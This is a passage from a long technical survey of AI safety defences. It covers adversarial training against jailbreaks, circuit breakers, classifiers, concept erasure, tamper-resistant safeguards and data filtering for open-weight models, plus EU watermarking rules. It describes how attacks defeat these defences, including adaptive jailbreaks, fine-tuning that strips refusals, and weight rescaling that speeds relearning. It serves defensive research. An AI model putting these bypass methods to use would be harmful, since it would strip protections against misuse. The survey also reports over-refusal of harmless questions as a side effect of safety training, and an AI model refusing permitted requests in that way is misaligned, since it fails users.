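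Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, so the software alternates between the two parts. It takes a few harmful requests and alters each one, step by step, to raise the loss. It then holds these fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. In the next round it searches again, because the old attacks may no longer be the worst for the new weights. The software also trains on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model could reach a very low loss by refusing everything.

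Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarial training can fail in two ways. The inner search may miss the most damaging change, or the training requests may differ from those people send. Most research has focused on the inner search.

### Searching for attacks in text

Searching for adversarial inputs is easy with images because a pixel's brightness is a number. One calculation, the gradient, shows how to adjust every pixel at once to raise the loss. Text doesn't allow such small steps because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The gradient can suggest promising replacement tokens, but the software still has to try them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG,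 a standard search method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one such string.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a method that made this search practical during training. GCG needed 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to produce a single attack on a model with 7 billion weights, so R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually. In each of 500 rounds, it picked eight attacks, ran five more search steps on each and then updated the model. Training took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours, whereas searching from scratch in every round would have taken about 1,300.

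The model learned from two losses:

*L*_away = −log(1 − *f*(*t* | *x*)) and *L*_toward = −log *f*(*r* | *x*)

where *f* is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, *t* is the harmful answer the attack aims for and *r* is a fixed refusal. If the model gives *t* a probability of 90 per cent, the first loss is 2.3, and at 10 per cent it is only 0.1. The second loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely.

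GCG attacks succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant open models at the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently from GCG, including those in which another language model rewrites the request. Averaged over all the attacks, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights both did better than R2D2. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while a comparable model without adversarial training scored 6.5.

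### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, avoided the search for words. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into new lists of numbers called activations. Like pixels, activations can change by any amount, so the gradient works well on them. If *f* stands for the earlier layers and *g* for the later ones, the attack looks for a disturbance δ that minimises

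*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where *ỹ* is the harmful answer and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with the disturbance in place. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers, spread evenly through the network.

This method trains the model on internal states that no known prompt produces, which could help against prompts nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't cover every prompt, because a real one may push the activations further than ε allows. Measured in passes through the network, it took nine times as much computing as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. The gap in processor time was smaller, with R2D2 taking about 36 times as much as this method.

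Sheshadri and colleagues tried six types of attack on Llama 3 8B. The most effective one against the original model succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 13.5 per cent, and adding adversarial training reduced it to 6.8 per cent. After adversarial training, the other five types each succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time or less. These results don't isolate the effect of disturbing the middle layers, because the training also disturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. The team still found prompts by hand that got past the adversarially trained model's refusals.

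The side effects looked small. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent, and the model's compliance with harmless requests fell from 100 to 99.8 per cent. With the older Llama 2 7B, compliance fell from 97.6 to 96.2 per cent with latent training and to 93.8 per cent with R2D2. The results of a later test with trickier questions were much less favourable.

### Circuit breakers

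*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a method that trains the model on examples of harmful text, without an inner search for attacks. The training makes the activations for harmful text point in a different direction from the original ones, while leaving those for ordinary text unchanged. If the model starts to write something harmful, its internal state should then no longer support a coherent continuation. In principle, this would work whatever prompt the attacker used. One variant of the training made the model more robust but less capable.

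Other researchers soon found ways past circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a success rate of 100 per cent by altering the embeddings, which an attacker can do only with access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100 per cent, using ordinary text prompts that another model had learned to write by trial and error. Their result matters more for hosted models, whose users can send only text.

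### Training on more natural prompts

A model that resists an optimised string may still comply when someone rewords or translates the request. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training data that covers too few of the ways people could phrase a request. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate prompts that would plausibly come before a given harmful answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained on these prompts while perturbing the embeddings, and called the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT).

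The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from a different benchmark. The first four columns of figures give the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. CAT disturbs only the embeddings, and MixAT combines these disturbances with text attacks.

| Training | Optimised strings | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest score |
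|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT performed much better overall than the other methods. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18 per cent of requests, against 75 per cent for MixAT. But DAT's big advantage was against diffusion-written prompts, the kind it had trained on. The experiment shows that this training carries over to new requests, but gives less reason to expect that it would work against an unfamiliar type of attack. When Hu and colleagues trained on the diffusion-written prompts without disturbing the embeddings, random variations still succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

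They also prove that the average loss on their generated prompts differs from the average loss on real ones by at most 2*M*ε. *M* is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from those that really precede harmful answers. The bound explains why a better prompt generator should help, but nobody can measure ε across everything people might write. The experiments provide more direct evidence. The success rate of diffusion-written attacks fell from 54 to 22 per cent as the number of prompts for each behaviour rose from 1 to 16.

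Every adversarially trained model in the table except the circuit-breaker model answered far fewer of the XSTest questions than the original did. The circuit-breaker model avoided this drop only because its training data included XSTest, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles other harmless questions. General ability hardly suffered, with DAT scoring 63.9 per cent on MMLU against 63.8 per cent for the original. The training mostly harmed the models' judgement about borderline questions, so a nurse asking about overdoses would notice the problem more than someone asking for a recipe. This pattern explains why latent adversarial training looked almost free of side effects in the 2024 tests.

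### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, whereas most researchers test a new defence with existing attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included special instructions to the model, separate filters and several kinds of training. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions that hijack the model. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. In the cases where both methods were tried, people collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

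Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from earlier work on image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only if it kept optimising attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2, latent adversarial training and DAT all meet the first condition. None of them was among the 12 defences they tested, so how these methods would fare against the same evaluators is unknown.

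The companies with the most advanced models can train against far more attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that helps train the model. To test whether the training generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker not used in training. Other tests used attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages. Astra resisted attacks in both kinds of test better than earlier models did.

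OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injections hidden in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so about one eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. A test with the security company Gray Swan showed a smaller improvement. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

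*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three of Anthropic's models, tested on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request hardly worked any more, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were ones that kept adapting. Newer versions of a model were not always more robust. But disguises still work on smaller models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), they were the most successful of five types of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Larger models within that range were no safer, and Mazeika and colleagues had found the same for models with up to 70 billion weights.

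### Training an image generator not to depict something

An image generator has no words in which to refuse, so developers train it to draw something else. This is called concept erasure, and the concept might be nudity, a living artist's style or a particular person. One early method, ESD, changes the network's output *v* for a prompt *c* that names the concept, so that it approaches

*v*₀(*x*; *t*, ∅) − η[*v*₀(*x*; *t*, *c*) − *v*₀(*x*; *t*, ∅)]

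where *v*₀ is the original network's output, ∅ is an empty prompt and η sets the strength. The part in square brackets is what naming the concept adds to the picture. By subtracting it, the trained network steers away from the concept wherever the original would have steered towards it.

Concept erasure changes how the network responds to certain words, but other inputs may still lead to the same picture. AdvUnlearn and RACE, both from 2024, therefore added adversarial training. An inner step searches for text embeddings that still make the altered network depict the concept, and an outer step trains the network not to respond to them. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), using more samples in the search makes the erasure more complete but takes more computing. The paper's method, S-GRACE, uses what the generator's text encoder has learned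 about meaning to find good attacks with less computing.

Even thorough defenses against text prompts can leave the concept in the network. *VisualErase* (2026) describes attacks that recover erased concepts using images instead of text. Someone with the model's weights could carry out these attacks, but not someone who can only type prompts into a hosted service. *VisualErase* counters them by specifying what the network should generate in place of the concept, instead of only changing its response to words.

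Erasing a concept more thoroughly also tends to damage harmless pictures. A model that can no longer draw one species of flower should still be able to draw closely related species, and one that can't draw nudity should still be able to draw a portrait. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to protect these related concepts. In its tests, the rival method RECE resisted attacks slightly better but left the model worse at drawing other things. *AEGIS* (2026) calls robust erasure without such damage "a central, unsolved problem".

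The amount of computing required also varies widely. In a test that erased ten concepts and then generated ten pictures on one graphics processor, ESD took about nine minutes and another method, SPM, took nearly two hours. *TEA* (2026) notes that some methods need no training because they edit the weights directly or steer each picture during generation. These methods remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and steering slows every request.

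### What a success rate measures

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A low success rate per attempt may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can automate the attempts.

The measured success rate of attacks also depends on who or what judges the answers. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to help, even if its instructions are wrong. This separates a model's willingness from its ability, but it exaggerates the danger from a model that is willing but incompetent. They also found that judging a longer or shorter stretch of the answer could change some older measures by up to 30 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the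 answers their automated judge marked as successful were false positives. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the ranking of the models changed with the measure of success.

A successful attack may not give the attacker much. One member of Mazeika's team spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of two older benchmarks, and found about half of them. Some attacks also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another.

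Benchmarks are most useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same attacks and judge. They can't show how much misuse takes place, because researchers choose the requests and nobody in the experiment intends to act on the answers. OpenAI warns that its tests are deliberately difficult and that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A low attack success rate doesn't rule out serious misuse either, since one person with a new method could cause it.

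### Classifiers around the model

Providers of hosted models can add classifiers that check conversations for harmful content. In theory, some models can't be protected by a filter weaker than themselves, but experiments show that filters can stop most of the attacks people try. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. That version also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

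The newer version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the activations the model has already computed. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe with a separate language model that processes both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. That is far below the refusal rates on XSTest, but most people's requests are very different from XSTest's questions, so the figures don't show that classifiers are better than adversarially trained models at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

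Testers spent more than 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts on the newer system and found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The older design had shown 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which is an attack that works on all the questions. But experts outside the testing programme found some for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

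The probe falls between judgement inside the model and judgement outside it, because it reads the model's internal state, in line with Ball and colleagues' theorem, but leaves the weights unchanged. The circuit-breaker paper had discussed this approach as an alternative to changing the activations. A provider can retrain a probe against a new attack much more easily than the whole model, and can apply different rules to different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

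Providers use both approaches. OpenAI switches off the production classifiers when it tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, and describes the result as one layer of Astra's protection. Anthropic's risk report lists real-time classifiers against biological and chemical weapons alongside offline monitoring, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The model's trained refusals stayed in place during that time, as they do in a downloaded model until someone retrains it to stop refusing.

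## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive retraining

Retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing usually takes very little work. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, can remove refusal training. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training models against simulated tampering, removing dangerous knowledge from finished models, and keeping that knowledge out of the training data. Keeping it out has given the strongest results so far, but researchers dispute what those results mean.

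### Why fine-tuning removes refusals

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. Like the password training in SudoLM, it only teaches the model when to withhold what it knows, so fine-tuning on examples of compliant answers can reverse it without having to teach the model anything new. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier study that described fine-tuning as adding a minimal "wrapper" to abilities that remain underneath.

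People can also remove safeguards by accident. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, the model may refuse less often than before. Hosted models have the same weakness if the provider lets customers fine-tune them.

Unlearning is meant to go deeper than refusal training by removing the knowledge itself from a finished model. In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps.

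### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also use adversarial training against changes to the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called their version TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". It looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E_attack[ *L*_harm(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · *L*_keep(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after somebody fine-tunes them, and *L*_harm is high if the fine-tuned model is good at the harmful task. E averages over a collection of simulated attacks. *L*_keep is high if, before any attack, the model has become worse at ordinary text or its internal values on that text have drifted from their earlier ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

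TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the software fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, measures how harmful the result is, then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them. Calculating how each original weight affected the outcome of 64 steps would take too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to each weight. It can then apply the adjustment that would make the attacked model less harmful directly to the original weights. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds to suppress knowledge related to weapons.

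The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*_harm. When training rewarded the model for doing badly on harmful text after an attack, the model learned to do very badly for the attacker's first few steps and then recovered. Rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over many possible next tokens, eventually held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons that don't ask for the dangerous details. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal values on a chosen subject. The "after" columns show scores averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

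| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR looked much better than RMU here, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The averages also make any defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only the one attack that works best. TAR was weaker against some attacks that used small add-on weights or unfamiliar settings. Protecting refusals was harder than suppressing knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against TAR and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary model, while TAR's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

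According to O'Brien and colleagues, two later outside evaluations of TAR, one of them by Qi's group, found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Qi and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. They advised researchers to claim protection only against attackers they had precisely defined and thoroughly tested against.

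### Removing one skill from a finished model

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability late in testing would want to remove it without affecting the model's other abilities. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether existing methods can do this. They required a method to work after an evaluation had found a problem, survive attacks on the weights, and leave related skills intact. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

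The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, invented facts about film directors, and the programming language Perl. Two models trained to withhold geography refused all 159 direct questions. When given a list of answers suggested by a small model that included the right one, each still picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model. This is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, but weaker evidence that the attack is useful, because the small model did about as well on its own over the full set.

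Perl was difficult to remove cleanly. In one run that edited every layer of an 8-billion-weight model, the share of programming problems it solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. When only a single layer was edited, all five runs reached the target without too much harm to Python, Bash or general text. But fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five models.

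Another experiment tested whether resistance to one attack carries over to others. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing after an attacker edits the weights directly, without any training. After such edits, these models still refused between 88.8 and 99.9 per cent of the time, while three ordinary refusal-trained models stopped refusing altogether. Eight steps of fine-tuning removed the refusals from all six.

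Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and release weights rounded to 16 bits, which erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. Rounding can therefore undo part of any unlearning that changes the weights only slightly, so the released model may retain more of the targeted knowledge than the version the developer tested. Rounding also erased 82 per cent of what the gentlest relearning attack had recovered, but it is not a defence, because stronger attacks kept almost all their gains.

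The prospects are better if the developer keeps the weights. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, compute an unlearning update of the form

θ + η*G*⁻¹∇*L*(θ)

where ∇*L* is the direction that makes the unwanted text less likely, η sets the size of the step, and *G* measures how strongly each change to the weights would disturb the model's output on ordinary text. Multiplying by *G*⁻¹ favours changes that cause little disturbance. Fine-tuning still weakens the effect, but the saved update often works again on the fine-tuned model. A hosted service could therefore let customers fine-tune a model and cheaply reapply the update before they use it. Nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy do the same.

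### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The study *Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, avoided the problem of deletion by keeping the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full collection for one model and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the others.

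The filter had two stages. The first searched the training collection for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. It approved any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covered more than 90 per cent of the collection. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents determined which of the remaining documents to discard. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

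The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent there. Both versions must have removed many harmless biology documents, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

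The team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, the model rated how likely each answer was without seeing the others, which makes it much harder to guess by elimination. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

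O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models about biological threats by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took some 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. The models' scores on the subject stayed low throughout. The researchers reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

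The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data, expecting the model to become harder to correct. This brought no convincing benefit, and the model's scores on the biology tests often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the model enough of the subject's vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions.

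### What filtering leaves open

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

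How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model's help to read it. But experts search the literature better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at finding and combining sources on it. For a hosted model, the same property is useful because the provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users.

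Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm and not others. In studies that filtered out toxic language, the resulting models did not reliably stay polite under attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with crimes. This hypothesis fits the results so far. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why it worked less well than other filtering.

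The experiment was small by today's standards. The models had no training as chatbots, and the team stopped once the unfiltered one reached about 50 per cent on the standard biology test. Larger models may be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless documents. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it cannot protect models that are already public.

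### Does missing information make relearning slow?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. If a filter removes a set of documents completely, the mutual information between those documents and the finished weights is zero, but an attacker may still need only one training step to retrain the model.

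One example is a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that takes an input *x* of either 1 or −1 and outputs *abx*. The attacker wants the output to equal *x*. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is always zero and gives no information about the right answer, but one step of training with a step size of 1 changes *a* to 1, which makes the output correct for both inputs. If both weights are zero, the output is also always zero and the model contains just as little information about the task, but the same training never changes either weight.

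The same arithmetic shows why two models that behave identically can learn at different speeds. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so they give the same output for every input. A small training step changes the product by about

η · *e* · (*a*² + *b*²)

where η is the step size and *e* is the remaining error. The sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the second model initially learns about 50 times as fast. Large language models also contain sets of weights that affect the output only through their product. Anyone with the file can enlarge one set and shrink the other without changing a single answer, and this takes one pass through those weights, with no training or data.

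Rosati and colleagues did this to the *Deep Ignorance* models and then fine-tuned them for 293 steps on biology questions from WMDP. They repeated each run three times. The last column gives the median number of steps before a model first answered 60 per cent of its training questions correctly.

| Model | Training questions | New questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
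| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the questions it was trained on. It also made the unfiltered model, whose training data included all the sensitive documents, look more resistant than the filtered one. Slow recovery in such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

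Rosati and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish the claim in their introduction that the original tamper-resistance results were "simply artifacts" of how the weights were arranged. They trained on quiz questions for 293 steps, while O'Brien's group trained on scientific documents for up to 10,000, and nobody has shown that rescaling would have defeated the filter in the longer test. The rescaled filtered model was still six percentage points behind on new questions, although that gap is uncertain too because there were only 100 of them. The questions came from a pool of 1,273 that included some a model can guess from the answer choices, so some of the improvement may be skill at quizzes. The formula for the speed of learning is for plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis.

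Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues narrow their conclusion about the *Deep Ignorance* models to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering may still slow attackers down. They rule out a guarantee based on missing information alone. O'Brien and colleagues did not offer such a guarantee, and wrote in 2025 that other attacks would probably extract more from their models than their own attacks had. But they did argue that filtering works because the model never acquires the knowledge. Someone would need to repeat the long test with rescaled weights to defend that explanation.

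### What an attack budget measures

Experiments on tamper resistance report how much effort an attack took, usually in steps, tokens or hours of computing. The cost that matters to an attacker is the cheapest route:

τ\*(θ) = min over all attacks *A* of τ(θ; *A*)

where τ(θ; *A*) is the effort that attack *A* needs to succeed against the weights θ. A successful attack in a laboratory shows that τ\* is no higher than what that attack cost. Failed attacks set no lower limit, because the minimum includes attacks that nobody has tried. In one of Rosati and colleagues' tests on a very small language model, an attack needed 280 steps to restore an unlearned skill. After rescaling, which left the model's answers unchanged, the same attack needed 25. A developer who had run only the first test might have advertised more than ten times the real protection.

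*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also get around its safeguards by manipulating its prompts or internal values, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged.

Even a correctly measured step budget may deter few people, because someone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. The attack of up to 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 processor-hours, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and the researchers suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble,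 but nobody knows how much of it an attack would need.

Making a safeguard expensive to remove also protects a model only until one person removes it and uploads the altered weights, which everyone else can then download for free. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already shared thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A safeguard that a lone amateur couldn't afford to remove may therefore offer little protection if a better-equipped group is willing to publish the altered weights.

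Developers could at least measure how much retraining a model's safeguards withstand before release, since they can't withdraw the weights afterwards. In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

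## Marking and detection in public use

Since August 2026, companies that offer generative AI in the European Union have been legally required to mark what it produces, whereas testing a model's safeguards against retraining is mostly voluntary. Far more people now receive marked content than took part in any experiment, but the public has few ways to check for the marks, especially in text.

### What European law requires

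Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

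The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. In June, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues set out how a company can comply in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). These independent academics drafted the Code with companies, civil society groups and other researchers. If the European Commission approved it, authorities would presume that a company following the Code complies with Article 50(2), according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars. Under the Code, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and companies may choose other methods. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports around 190 signatories. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that only 82 signed the part that applies to providers.

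Providers who sign the Code must normally mark pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata, as in Content Credentials, and an imperceptible watermark, which may survive if someone strips the metadata. A closed product that prevents its output from leaving, such as a teaching device, needs only one of these layers. The Code treats plain text as unable to carry metadata, so text needs only a watermark, which is compulsory above 200 tokens (about 150 English words).

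That threshold is ambitious. In Meta's TextSeal experiments, the detector found only 53.6 per cent of English answers averaging about 150 tokens, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that detection may be less reliable at such lengths. They require providers to demonstrate low error rates but don't say how low. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own tests, which the authorities can review.

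Providers must also test their marks against ordinary changes, including screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Earlier experiments showed that paraphrasing and translation can remove much of a text watermark. But the Code requires robustness only to the extent technically feasible, so a provider may be able to comply even if a determined paraphraser can usually remove its watermark.

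Providers must offer detection for free, but those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. They may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or certain other groups. If a company stops running its detector without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check older content. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make it easier to find the right detector. They can agree on a common way to send queries, put a readable pointer to the detector in the content, build a shared detector, or use a comparable method.

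### How open-weight models lost their marking duty

The Code originally went much further on open-weight models. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) proposed that signatories releasing such models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". This was meant to help companies that build services on a downloaded model. Before release, signatories who developed generative models, open or hosted, would also have had to mark the models' output and provide a way to detect it.

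According to the draft's glossary, "security is inherently limited" for marks that come with a downloadable model, because the key must also come with the model, at least implicitly. This is partly true of the methods described earlier. For example, GaussMark's key is present in the published weights as a small amount of noise, but users can't read it without the original weights.

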